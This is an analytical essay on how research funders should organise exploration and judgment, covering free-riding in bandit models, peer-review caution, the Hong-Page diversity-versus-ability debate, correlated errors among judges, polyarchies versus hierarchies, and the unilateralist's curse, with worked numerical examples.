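Players can do better by taking turns testing. Keller and colleagues found that players learn faster when they share the testing more evenly. If players swap roles after smaller and smaller amounts of work, they can come close to the efficient total amount of testing, but they still do it too slowly.

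These results assume that each player's behavior depends only on the current value of p, so nobody can punish a free-rider. Hörner and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, dropped this assumption and proved that fully efficient equilibria exist in a broad class of such games, including Bolton and Harris's. A handful of foundations that see each other's grants every year could plausibly sustain an arrangement in which each keeps funding a line of research as long as the others do. Dozens of funders that barely know one another would find this harder.

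Secrecy can also increase exploration. In *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026), players who can't see each other's results experiment at least as much as players who can, and sometimes more than is socially optimal. One reason is that a player who keeps testing may persuade others that its early results were good. Funders who keep their results private might therefore explore more, but they could also waste money on a method that one of them already had reason to drop.

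People in laboratory experiments free-ride, but not exactly as the theory predicts. Hoelzemann and Klein's *Bandits in the lab* (2021) found behavior consistent with strategic free-riding, but also "lonely pioneers" and frequent switching. Boyce, Bruner and McKee's *Be My Guinea Pig* (2009) used a simpler game with two players and two periods, and found that players undervalued information. But when only one player took the risk in the first period, at least 96 percent of the time it was the player the theory predicted.

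### Scientists left to themselves

Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, brought free-riding into network epistemology. They use "scientific state of nature" to mean a community whose members all decide for themselves what to work on. Their simulated scientists face a bandit problem but, unlike those in Zollman's earlier models, have a probability ε of testing an option they believe to be worse. A higher ε keeps more options under test, which protects the community from settling on the wrong one.

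Scientists who each choose their own ε explore less than would be best for them all. Suppose that testing the unpopular method lowers a scientist's expected success by 1 unit and gives each of 20 colleagues information worth 0.2 units. The colleagues gain 4 units in total, but no individual scientist has a reason to run the test.

Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that we can't simply assume that science is most efficient without institutional control, and that actively encouraging unpopular, risky work would sometimes improve it. According to Wu and O'Connor's *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2022), Kummerfeld and Zollman see a possible role for funding bodies and award-giving organizations in encouraging such work.

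The simulation is a good counterexample to the presumption, which is close to Polanyi's view of science. It is weaker evidence for any particular intervention, because it shows that improvement is possible without showing that a real agency would achieve it. Scientists' motives also matter. Kitcher's prize-seekers had a private reason to try the less crowded method, and a strong enough reward for being first could offset some of the free-riding.

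### How proposals make research cautious

A coordinator could correct the shortage of exploration only if it were willing to fund risky work, and the usual way of awarding grants discourages this. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research...* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) compares ex ante review, in which reviewers judge a proposal, with ex post review, in which they judge finished work.

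If research is valuable when it changes what people believe, then the expected value of an experiment is the probability of each outcome multiplied by the value of the resulting change in belief, summed over all outcomes. This value depends on whose probabilities are used and whose beliefs might change.

In their example, an experiment can establish for certain whether there is life on Mars. Seventy percent of researchers are already sure that there isn't, and the other 30 percent are just as sure that there is. The result is worth 1 to anyone it proves wrong and 0 to everyone else. A scientist who believes in Martian life expects the experiment to change the minds of 70 percent of the field, and so values it at 0.7. Reviewers who consider only what they themselves would learn value it at 0, because none of them expects a surprise. If they consider what their colleagues would learn, they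 value it on average at 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

Their more general model measures the error in a belief by the square of its distance from the truth. Suppose reviewers give an unusual claim a probability r of being true, and a conclusive test is available. An investigator who is sure of the claim expects the test to be worth (1 − r)², while the reviewers expect it to be worth r(1 − r). If r is 10 percent, the investigator expects 0.81 and the reviewers expect 0.09. Testing an open question, to which the reviewers give a probability of 50 percent, is worth 0.25 to both sides. The investigator would therefore rather test the unusual claim, while the reviewers would rather fund the open question.

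When reviewers judge finished work (ex post review), investigators can act on private convictions and be rewarded if they turn out to be right. A proposal has to succeed on the reviewers' beliefs alone. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that proposals will therefore inevitably be more cautious than the finished work in prestigious journals, even if no reviewer dislikes risk. They don't claim that this is bad for science, since many investigators with unusual convictions are wrong and the model does not evaluate whose beliefs are better.

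Funders can change some of this by asking reviewers what the field would learn from an experiment, rather than what they themselves would learn. If half the reviewers are sure of one answer and half are sure of the other, a conclusive test is worth 0 by the private standard and 0.5 by the public one. If they are all undecided, it is worth 0.25 by either. Asking about the field will therefore favor experiments that settle disputes, which would otherwise go unresolved. This matters especially in a preparadigmatic field, which has many disputes.

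Having several funders can also help, but only if their reviewers disagree. Suppose that reviewers at four funders give the unusual claim a 10 percent chance and those at the fifth give it 50 percent. The average value of the test is about 0.12, so a sole funder that averaged all the reviewers' scores would prefer the open question. The fifth funder, deciding alone, would value testing the unusual claim as much as testing the open question. Funding agencies commonly average reviewers' scores, and *Choose Your Moments* notes that this disadvantages novel ideas.

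### How paying for results makes research cautious

Rewarding finished work has its own problem, which Gross and Bergstrom (2024) describe in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*. Scientists choose how hard to work and how much risk to take, but the people who reward them see only what they produce. A failed project may mean that the scientist took a worthwhile risk or did very little work.

In their numerical example, e is effort and r is now the chance that a project fails despite full effort. The chance of a publishable result is e(1 − r), and the average value of such a result is r, because riskier projects lead to bigger discoveries. Expected output is therefore

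er(1 − r)

which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when scientists work as hard as they can and half their projects fail.

If scientists get the same pay whatever they produce, they have no reason to work. A fixed bonus for each publication makes them work, but on the safest projects, which in this example are worthless. Pay in proportion to the value of the results is better, but because scientists value a steady income, they accept a failure rate of only one third, which gives an output of 0.22.

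A planner interested only in output could reach 0.25 by rewarding major discoveries much more and minor ones less. Scientists would dislike this, because many would receive little reward for honest work. The scheme they would choose spreads rewards more evenly and yields 0.203. On this account, scientists can sincerely want more risk-taking and still support a system that discourages it.

Gross and Bergstrom prove that rewards lead scientists to take less risk than would be most productive when effort affects only the chance of a publishable result. For more realistic cases, they offer a second numerical example and an intuition, but no general proof. They also treat all scientists as alike and each project as a single attempt, although real scientists can combine safe and risky projects over a career.

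In the model, funders who can see effort can remove the pressure to avoid risk by paying people who work hard and fail as much as those who succeed, even if the funders can't tell how risky each project was. A program officer with a dozen grantees might be able to watch them closely enough to do this, although a large scientific community can't monitor its members that way.

Selection can also favor caution. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor 2019) reports simulations in which risk-taking spreads through a community only when the rewards for risky successes are large enough, because labs that take risks succeed less often. A funder that renews grants mainly on past output would add to this selection for caution, even if it also ran a separate program for risky research.

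### Which problem do funders have?

Small funders have a stronger incentive to free-ride. A foundation with 2 percent of a field's money pays the whole cost of a risky grant but, if it cares only about its own program, counts little of the benefit. It can also save staff time by waiting for a larger funder to evaluate an unfamiliar proposal. Philanthropic funders that care about the result no matter who paid for it have much less reason to free-ride, but they may still fail to fund a risky project because each assumes that another will.

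A dominant funder has less reason to free-ride, but applicants have more reason to tailor their proposals to its taste. Suppose that it has $8 million, that two small funders with different tastes have $1 million each, and that 50 applicants divide among the three in proportion to the money available. About 40 will write for the dominant funder. Many approaches then never reach a reviewer, and the funder may take the similarity of the proposals it receives as evidence that the field agrees with it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) warns that research can be selected for satisfying evaluators while contributing less to discovery, and that automation lets researchers adapt to such rewards faster.

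The number of funders affects risk-taking in two opposite ways. Scientists who dislike the planner's uneven rewards can move to a more forgiving funder, so competition makes those rewards hard to maintain. But failure is more frightening when there is only one funder, because a scientist who loses its confidence can't apply elsewhere. A sole funder that wants risky proposals would have to credibly promise that an honest failure won't count against the applicant.

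### What a coordinator must know and want

The planner in the bandit models sees every result and knows how to interpret it. Wu and O'Connor argue that funding bodies could approximate such a planner by reserving a small share of their money for the less promising theories, with long-term grants to protect the labs that work on them. Somebody would have to keep track of all the research under way, including results that are not widely known. This is easier in a field where one or a few funders dominate. If there are many, they would need to coordinate explicitly.

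A coordinator also needs scientists to agree on what the results mean, which is harder to achieve. Wu and O'Connor point out that successes in a bandit model are easy to observe and compare, whereas scientists often disagree about which theory a finding supports. When they disagree, a coordinator can't calculate the best amount of exploration, however much information it collects. Wu and O'Connor suggest lotteries, perhaps weighted toward the preferred approaches, when the disagreement is legitimate and the field doesn't need an answer quickly.

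A planner can also lose its advantage by acting on the average of the funders' beliefs. Suppose that four of the five funders in the earlier example think a new method has a 5 percent chance of being good and the fifth thinks it has a 40 percent chance. The average is 12 percent, which is below the planner's threshold of 1/7, so the planner would never test the method. The fifth funder, acting independently, would test it, because 40 percent is above the independent funder's threshold of 1/3. If the method succeeded, the other four would learn from the result.

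The coordinator must also be patient. With the same numbers, a planner that discounted the future ten times as heavily would stop testing at 40 percent, sooner than the patient but self-interested funders, who stop at 33 percent. A large foundation whose board expects visible results within a year or two could therefore explore less than the uncoordinated funders it replaced.

Finally, a funder may need to offer more than grants. In Carnehl and Schneider's model (*A Quest for Knowledge*, 2022), research on unusually novel questions can benefit later researchers enough to justify a poor immediate return. People will attempt it only if they are promised rewards after the discovery. Those rewards can come many years later, so researchers have to believe that the funder will still exist and have the same goals when they succeed.

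## Diverse groups compared with groups of the ablest

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, describe a simulation in which groups drawn at random from a pool of problem solvers did better than groups of the pool's best individuals. The finding matters to a coordinator hiring people to find and judge projects, for whom the obvious policy is to hire the ablest. Hong and Page summed it up as "diversity trumps ability", a much broader claim than the actual result. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports that people have since cited the result in support of a university's diversity requirement and in a brief to the US Supreme Court.

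### Searching a ring

In the simulation, the possible solutions are 2,000 points on a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. An agent is an ordered list of three different step sizes, such as (1, 4, 11). This agent checks the point one step ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then checks four points ahead, then eleven, then one again, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. Its score is the average value of its stopping points over all 2,000 starting points.

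A group searches in relay. The first agent goes as far as it can, the second continues from there, and the group stops only when none of its members can find an improvement. Hong and Page compared the agents with the highest individual scores with agents drawn at random, averaging over 50 trials:

| Group | Best individuals | Random individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, step sizes from 1 to 12 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
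| 20 agents, step sizes from 1 to 12 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| 10 agents, step sizes from 1 to 20 | 93.5 | 96.1 |

Random groups outscore groups of the best agents by small but consistent margins. When Grim and colleagues repeated the simulation with groups of nine, the random group scored higher on 97.6 percent of 1,000 rings. Individual agents also differed little in ability. In one typical run, the best of the 1,320 possible agents scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so a group could gain variety while losing very little individual ability.

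### A ring small enough to check

An example with six points on a ring shows why the best agents get stuck in the same places. The points, numbered 1 to 6, have the values 20, 10, 90, 60, 40 and 100. Each agent has two different step sizes chosen from 1, 2 and 3, and the order matters, so there are six agents.

| Step sizes | Individual score | Where the agent can get stuck below the top |
|---|---|---|
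| 1 and 2 | 95.0 (1 first) or 96.7 (2 first) | Point 3, value 90 |
| 2 and 3 | 90.0 (2 first) or 80.0 (3 first) | Point 5, value 40 |
| 1 and 3 | 86.7 in either order | Point 4, value 60 |

At point 3, an agent with steps 1 and 2 looks at points 4 and 5, finds both lower, and stops, although the top is only three points away. The two best individuals both have these steps, so neither can help the other at point 3. As a pair they score at most 96.7, the same as the better of them scores alone.

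Two agents with different pairs of step sizes have all three sizes between them, and the only point where both get stuck is the top. They always score 100, even if their individual scores are 80.0 and 86.7. Of the 15 possible pairs of agents, 12 are of this kind. A pair drawn at random therefore averages about 98, more than the two best individuals.

### What the theorem assumes

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the simulation. Its premises, including some that they left unstated, are these:

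- Everyone ranks the solutions in the same way, and one solution is the best.
- No two solutions have the same value.
- No agent ever makes a solution worse, and an agent that has stopped gains nothing by trying again.
- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one agent can find an improvement.
- One agent has a higher average score than any other.
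- A group goes on until none of its members can improve the solution.
- The pool contains unlimited copies of every agent, and the groups can be as large as the proof requires.

The result depends mostly on the premise that somebody can always find an improvement, which means that a group containing every kind of agent will always reach the best solution. Under the premise about copies, a large enough pool contains so many copies of the best agent that they fill every place in the group of the best. Each copy starts where the original got stuck and can't improve on it, so that group does no better than the best agent working alone.

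In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson illustrated the proof with a die whose six faces each represent a different agent. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six agents, and a group with all six always finds the best solution. Ten thousand throws will include the best agent more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that agent. The theorem therefore compares a group containing every agent with copies of a single agent, which makes the random group's advantage unsurprising.

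Thompson also found that the theorem was false as first stated, because Hong and Page had not ruled out ties. Agents could move back and forth between two equally good solutions without ever reaching the best one. Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that a simple tie-breaking rule solves this, just as a shopper who likes apples and oranges equally can still buy one. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, answers that choosing between the two equal solutions doesn't help anyone find the better third one. Romaniega is right, but the gap is easy to close by assuming that someone can always find a strict improvement, though this makes it more obvious that the premises already contain the conclusion.

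A more serious problem is how people use the theorem. Hong and Page introduced their work with the example of an organization that tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between 20 of the highest scorers and 20 drawn at random. Romaniega points out that the theorem doesn't apply to that choice, because the 20 high scorers are different people, not copies of one person.

Romaniega also proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion. It assumes that one member of the more varied group makes one particular solution worse, and that a group stops when two members keep reversing each other's changes. The less varied group, whose members never make a solution worse, then always finds the best solution, while the more varied group sometimes stops before reaching it. Romaniega claims only that small changes to the premises can reverse the result, not that the theorem describes real groups.

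In Romaniega's example with three agents and four solutions, the two weaker agents together outperform the best one on the theorem's measure, the average value reached. They average 0.81, and the best agent averages 0.75. Romaniega's objection that they can outperform the best agent only by including it in their group is therefore too strong.

### Randomness or coverage

The theorem can't fully explain the simulation either, because the large ring violates its main premise. If no agent can look more than 20 points ahead, every agent gets stuck at the second-highest point on the ring unless the highest is within the next 20 points, and the chance of that is about 1 percent. Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness. Computer scientists have long known that random procedures often do better than carefully designed ones. Groups that Thompson built to be as diverse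 as possible did worse than the median random group.

Hong and Page's measure of diversity explains this. They compared two agents' lists position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different even though they contain the same steps. On the small ring, the two best agents are as diverse as possible by this measure, but they get stuck at the same point. With 20 step sizes available, ten agents could get a perfect diversity score using only ten sizes among them, while ten random agents would have about 16 different sizes on average.

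According to Grim and colleagues, Daniel Singer showed in 2019 that diverse groups beat random ones if diversity is measured differently. Singer's measure, as quoted in Duijf's *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, is how much of the range of possible methods the group covers. Grim and colleagues likewise found that groups chosen to cover as many step sizes as possible did significantly better than random groups. Thompson's printed lists fit this explanation, since the ten best agents had 10 of the 20 step sizes among them and the ten random agents had 19.

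Singer's answer convincingly explains the simulation. It is also more useful to a funder than the slogan, because choosing advisers at random is only a crude way to get coverage. The funder could instead find out what its current advisers tend to miss and look for someone who would notice it.

### When skill carries over

Grim and colleagues raised a different objection, that the "best" agents are not experts. On one random ring, all nine top agents used the steps 4 and 12, but on the next two rings none of the top nine used either. An agent's success on one problem did not predict its success on another, so the best agents were only the luckiest. Grim and colleagues argued that an expert should also do well on new problems of the same kind.

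They therefore made the ring smoother by giving random values to only some points and joining these with straight lines. When the average distance between those points was more than four, groups of the best agents beat random groups. At about the same smoothness, agents' scores on one ring began to predict their scores on another. The best agents nearly always had a step of 1, for climbing the slope they were on, and often one of 12, for jumping across valleys.

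At a smoothness of six, groups of experts averaged 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly above the 0.756 for random groups. The experts' advantage also depended on other settings. At a smoothness of eight, random groups took the lead again when agents could choose from 24 step sizes instead of 12. Random groups also did better when all members searched from the same point at once and then continued from the best result, instead of taking turns. Random groups had the advantage when groups were larger, and expert groups when they were smaller. Mixed groups often did better than either.

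Expertise that carries over from one problem to another therefore does not guarantee that a group of experts will outperform a diverse group. It makes ability worth funding, but the group still needs enough different methods. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which also replicated Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models are not reliable evidence of when it does.

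### Three grantmakers rate a proposal

Page is also known for the diversity prediction theorem, which people often cite together with the result about problem solvers. It has nothing to do with searching. It concerns a group that estimates a number by averaging its members' estimates. If the true value is θ, the n individual estimates are s₁ to sₙ, and their average is c, then

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − c)².

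The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. This is true of any set of numbers.

Suppose that three grantmakers rate a proposal whose true value, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 60. The table shows three possible sets of ratings:

| Ratings | Average rating | Average individual squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
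| 40, 70, 85 | 65 | 375 | 350 | 25 |
| 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40, 70, 100 | 70 | 700 | 600 | 100 |

The first panel's members are much less accurate individually than the second's, but their errors partly cancel, so the panel comes closer to the truth. The third panel has even more variance than the first but does worse, because changing a single rating from 85 to 100 raised the average individual error by more than it raised the variance.

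The formula therefore does not imply that adding diversity reduces error. Romaniega quotes a lecture in which Page seems to make this mistake by saying that a crowd can go badly wrong only if its members think alike. Romaniega acknowledges that Page elsewhere warns against choosing the group with the most diverse predictions, because its members would have to be less accurate on average.

The formula does guarantee that the squared error of the average rating is no larger than the average of the members' squared errors. That is a good reason to collect several ratings when a funder can't tell which grantmaker is the most accurate. How much averaging helps depends on how far the members' errors point in the same direction, which the formula can't predict. The formula also requires a true value against which to measure error. In a preparadigmatic field, one grantmaker may give 40 and another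 85 because they want different things from research, and their average of 62.5 may then measure nothing that either of them cares about.

### Does a good record predict good grants?

Most grantmaking panels make a yes-or-no decision, the kind Duijf simulates. Each judge consults five of 13 or 17 sources of evidence and follows the majority of those five. Some sources are more reliable than others, so the best judges tend to rely on the same few. Duijf compares panels of the nine best judges with panels of nine whose sources overlap as little as possible.

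The expert panels did better when the sources pointed to the right answer only 55 or 60 percent of the time on average, while the diverse panels did better at 70 and 75 percent. These results hardly changed when the judges shared their evidence instead of only their opinions. But when they voted on their opinions, the expert panel was at most 1.7 percentage points more accurate than its best member, so a funder that could identify that person would gain little accuracy by paying for the other eight.

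Weak evidence seems to favor panels of experts, and evidence about proposals in a young field is usually weak. But a funder has only past results for identifying experts, whereas Duijf calculates each judge's exact accuracy before choosing the panel. Suppose that nine grantmakers each succeed with 20 percent of their grants and a tenth grantmaker succeeds with 30 percent. After 20 grants each, the tenth will have the best record only about 36 percent of the time, if ties are broken at random. This also assumes that the funder can recognize a success, but in a field with little feedback, success may take many years to establish or remain in dispute.

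Some skills probably carry over from one grant to the next. A grantmaker who can spot a badly designed experiment, or tell whether a team is likely to finish its work, should be able to do so again. It is much harder to establish that a grantmaker can pick the right direction for a field. If one line of work has recently done well, the grantmakers with the best records will mostly be those who backed it. They resemble the nine agents who all used steps 4 and 12, and the next problem may require a different approach.

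A funder could test this the way Grim and colleagues tested their agents. It could divide its past grants into two sets, preferably from different periods or subfields, and check whether the grantmakers who did best on one set also did best on the other. If the two rankings are unrelated, the funder has no reason to fill a panel with the people at the top of either. Most young fields will have too few finished grants for a clear answer, so a funder shouldn't put much weight on small differences between track records.

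### Choosing one panel

Ability still matters when confidence in the ranking is low. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026) distinguishes variety among the people searching, which can make up for a lack of individual ability, from variety among the options, which makes good judgment more valuable. If all proposals were equally good, it wouldn't matter who chose. In a young field, some proposals are probably worth far more than others, so a panel that can tell them apart even slightly is worth having.

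A sensible compromise is to require basic competence and then, among the people who meet that standard, choose those who bring different approaches. For example, a panel with three people who judge proposals mainly by their mathematics may gain more from a competent experimentalist than from a fourth mathematician with a slightly better record. A panel of three has less room for such variety than a panel of nine, and should give more weight to ability.

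Hong and Page are concerned with variety in how people approach problems. They distinguish this from variety in background, which may or may not go with it, and caution that groups with varied backgrounds often have more conflict and more trouble communicating. For example, five reviewers from five institutions may all have learned to judge proposals the same way.

### Why this is not a case for several funders

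These results do not require separate budgets. A single foundation can appoint a varied panel, and five foundations can still all appoint the same kind of expert.

Separate budgets could even lose some of the benefit. Page explains in *Making the Difference* that the gain in problem solving comes from combining people's tools, not from holding a portfolio of separate attempts. On the six-point ring, suppose two agents start at point 1. Working alone, the agent that tries a step of 2 and then a step of 1 gets stuck at 90, and the one that tries a step of 1 and then a step of 3 gets stuck at 60. Working in relay, they reach 100, because the second agent can take a step of 3 from where the first stopped. Two funders who see only each other's finished grants would be left with the 90 and the 60. To get the full benefit, they would have to work on each other's unfinished ideas, as members of one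 panel can.

A varied panel also doesn't necessarily fund a variety of approaches. In Hong and Page's model, a group searches until all its members stop at the same solution, and a panel of very different people may likewise agree on one project and give it all the money.

Like the landscape models, Hong and Page's model assumes that everyone recognizes an improvement. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* points out that scientists who work with the same approaches can still disagree about the worth of those approaches. If they sit on a single panel, they may keep overruling each other or settle on a project that none of them thinks is very good. Giving separate budgets to several funders, or to each member of one funder's panel, avoids this.

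## Correlated error among funders and among projects

Separate budgets protect a field from one person's mistake only if the other budget holders don't make the same mistake. In Kitcher's model, a shared wrong estimate was enough to put all 20 chemists on crystallography, no matter who made the decision.

Funders' errors can be correlated, so that when one funder wrongly rejects a proposal, the others probably do too. Projects can also tend to fail together, regardless of who chose them. Either can happen without the other. Five funders who decide independently may back five projects that rely on the same doubtful assumption, because every applicant relies on it, while a single funder can choose five unrelated projects.

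### What ten opinions are worth

Suppose that n judges each rate a proposal and a funder averages their ratings. Each judge's error has variance σ², and r is the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance of the average is the sum of n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

(nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²)/n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

With m independent judges, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgments:

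m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation r between funders' errors is 0.5, the average rating of ten funders is only as accurate as that of 1.8 independent ones. A hundred funders are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more can never raise the figure above 2, or 1/r in general. A correlation of 0.5 means that half the variance of each funder's error comes from something they all share, such as the same misleading experiment, and averaging can only reduce the other half. If a typical error is 20 points on a 100-point scale, averaging ten independent ratings reduces it to about 6 points, but averaging ten ratings with this correlation reduces it only to about 15.

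Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper bounds on precision in such cases "tend to be remarkably low". Their result affects whom a funder should hire. Suppose a funder has one judge, with an error variance of 1, and can add a second. One candidate is an equally accurate colleague whose errors correlate with the first judge's at 0.8, and the other is an outsider whose errors are independent. Averaging the two judges' estimates gives an error variance of 0.9 with the colleague and a lower one with the outsider, even if the outsider's own error variance is 2.5. Page's diversity prediction theorem also describes how errors cancel in this way, but only after the true value is known.

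Correlation also limits the accuracy of majority votes. If nine jurors are each right 60 percent of the time and err independently, the majority is right 73 percent of the time, and a large enough jury is almost always right, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. If the jurors err independently only half the time, and otherwise all adopt a single verdict that is right 60 percent of the time, the majority of nine is right 67 percent of the time, and no jury of any size can do better than 80 percent. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion about large juries still holds if the average correlation between votes is low enough.

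### Agreement and shared error

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell. The forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Broomell and Budescu take these figures to suggest that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile.

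However, these correlations are between the experts' judgments, which can agree because they are accurate as well as because they share errors. If the experts' errors vary as much as the true values do, a correlation of 0.60 between judgments implies a correlation of only 0.20 between errors. The 13 forecasters would then be equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, whereas putting 0.60 into the formula gives 1.6. A funder has to compare its judges' ratings with how the projects turned out to learn how much the judges' errors overlap.

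Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, made this kind of comparison using expert forecasts that could later be checked against true values. The accuracy of one expert's central estimates depended only modestly on the accuracy of another's, and agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel would perform. This is encouraging, but these forecasts have a definite right answer, while judgments about which research direction will matter have much less to keep them independent of fashion.

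Experts' errors can be correlated even if the experts never talk to each other. Broomell and Budescu model a judgment as a weighted average of several cues plus random noise, and find that the correlation between cues is especially important to how strongly experts' judgments correlate. For example, one funder might judge applicants only by their publications and another only by their references. If these two cues have a correlation of 0.7 and there is no noise, the funders' judgments also have a correlation of 0.7. Noise makes judgments less correlated but also less accurate, so a lower correlation is not always better.

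### How many people have to say yes

An applicant who can approach five separate funders needs only one of them to say yes. In 1986, the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared this arrangement, which they call a polyarchy, with a hierarchy, in which everyone must approve. A proposal that has to pass a program officer, a committee and a board faces a hierarchy. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz 1988) also considers committees that require an intermediate number of approvals.

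Each rule reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose that each funder wrongly rejects a good project with probability 0.7 and wrongly accepts a harmful one with probability 0.05. If any one of five independent funders can approve a project, all five reject the good one 17 percent of the time, as in the $10 million example, but at least one accepts the harmful one with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. The last two columns of the table show the results if all five share a single verdict half the time.

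| Rule | Misses a good project (independent) | Funds a harmful one (independent) | Misses a good project (half shared) | Funds a harmful one (half shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One funder decides | 70% | 5% | 70% | 5% |
| Any one of five can approve | 17% | 23% | 43% | 14% |
| At least two of five must approve | 53% | 2% | 61% | 4% |
| All five must approve | 99.8% | almost 0% | 85% | 2.5% |

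Correlation makes every group behave more like a single funder. For a polyarchy, this means missing more good projects but funding fewer harmful ones.

Requiring two approvals is better than relying on one funder in both respects, even when the funders' judgments are partly correlated. Whether it is also better than requiring one approval depends on how much damage a harmful project does compared with the benefit of a good one. If good and harmful projects are equally common and the funders' judgments are independent, requiring one approval is better as long as the damage is less than about 1.8 times the benefit.

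Centralization also links decisions over time. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) found that the quality of appointed managers varies more over time when one authority makes the appointments. A foundation whose head appoints every program officer faces a similar risk, because one poor choice at the top can lead to many poor choices below.

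### The same money for everyone

The table leaves out the budget. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, with 100 good projects and 900 useless ones, and that a funder accepts useless projects at the same rate as harmful ones. A single funder accepts 30 good projects and 45 useless ones. If five independent funders apply the same standard, they accept 287 different projects between them, which would cost almost four times as much. With a fixed total budget, each of the five has to be stricter.

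How much they lose by this can be worked out if every judge gives each proposal a score with a normally distributed error, and funders accept the proposals that score above some cutoff. Setting the cutoff so that each arrangement funds 75 projects gives these results:

| Who chooses the 75 projects | Good projects funded, independent errors | Good projects funded, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
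| One funder with one judge | 30 | 30 |
| Five funders with one judge each, any of whom can approve | 40 | 34 |
| One funder that averages the scores of five judges | 62 | 38 |

Under the budget, five independent funders find 40 good projects instead of 83. That is still better than one funder with one judge, because five people have read each proposal. But one funder that averages five judges' scores does much better than the five funders, so the gain comes from the extra judgments, not the extra funders. Correlated errors remove most of the advantage of either arrangement.

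Averaging works this well only because all five judges estimate the same thing with equal accuracy. It still disadvantages a novel idea that only one of them understands.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859, the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia to hunt. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the danger of letting any member of a group take an action that affects everybody. The person who acts is usually the one who most overestimates the benefits.

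In their model, N people each estimate the value of an initiative and go ahead if the estimate is positive. The true value is V*, and F(x) is the probability that a person's error is below x. If V* is negative, the probability that somebody goes ahead anyway is

1 − F(−V*)^N.

If a project's true value V* is −1 and each person's estimate of it has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one person judges the project worthwhile and goes ahead is 16 percent with one person, 50 percent with four and 58 percent with five. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased toward action. The unilateralist's curse is the error a polyarchy makes when it accepts a harmful project because one member approves it, and the risk is smaller when the members' errors are correlated.

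The unilateralist's curse affects research funding only when a project can harm people other than its funder. A useless project wastes its funder's money, but if one foundation funds a study that teaches people how to build a weapon, it puts everyone at risk, including the foundations that turned the study down.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole is no longer biased toward action. They suggest three ways to do this.

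One option is to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. This may not produce agreement, and sharing dangerous information may itself cause harm.

Another is for each person to ask what the initiative is probably worth if everybody else has judged it worse, much as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less than the item seems to be worth. If initiatives are worth zero on average and their values vary as much as the errors do, two people should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four people only on one above 1. The effect is large:

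| Who decides | Chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a project worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One funder, acting on any positive estimate | 16% | 84% |
| Four funders, each acting on any positive estimate | 50% | 99.9% |
| Four funders, each acting on an estimate above 1 | 9% | 94% |

Four cautious funders are safer than one and less likely to miss a good project. To judge how cautious to be, each funder needs to know roughly how many others are considering the project and how independent their estimates are. Funders that mostly copy each other need less of this caution.

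The remaining way is to defer to the group when acting, even while still disagreeing with it. People can follow existing laws and institutions, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until participants at a conference at Asilomar the following February could agree on guidelines.

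A majority vote works well in this model because people are as likely to overestimate an initiative's value as to underestimate it, so most of them recognize a good one. In the earlier example, where each funder rejects 70 percent of good projects, a majority vote among five funders would reject 84 percent of them. Voting on every grant would therefore leave unfunded much of the unusual work that separate funders exist to support.

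The opposite problem arises when any one member can block a project. If an expensive instrument needs money from all five foundations, the most pessimistic foundation decides whether it is funded. With the same errors, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one foundation blocks a project worth +1.

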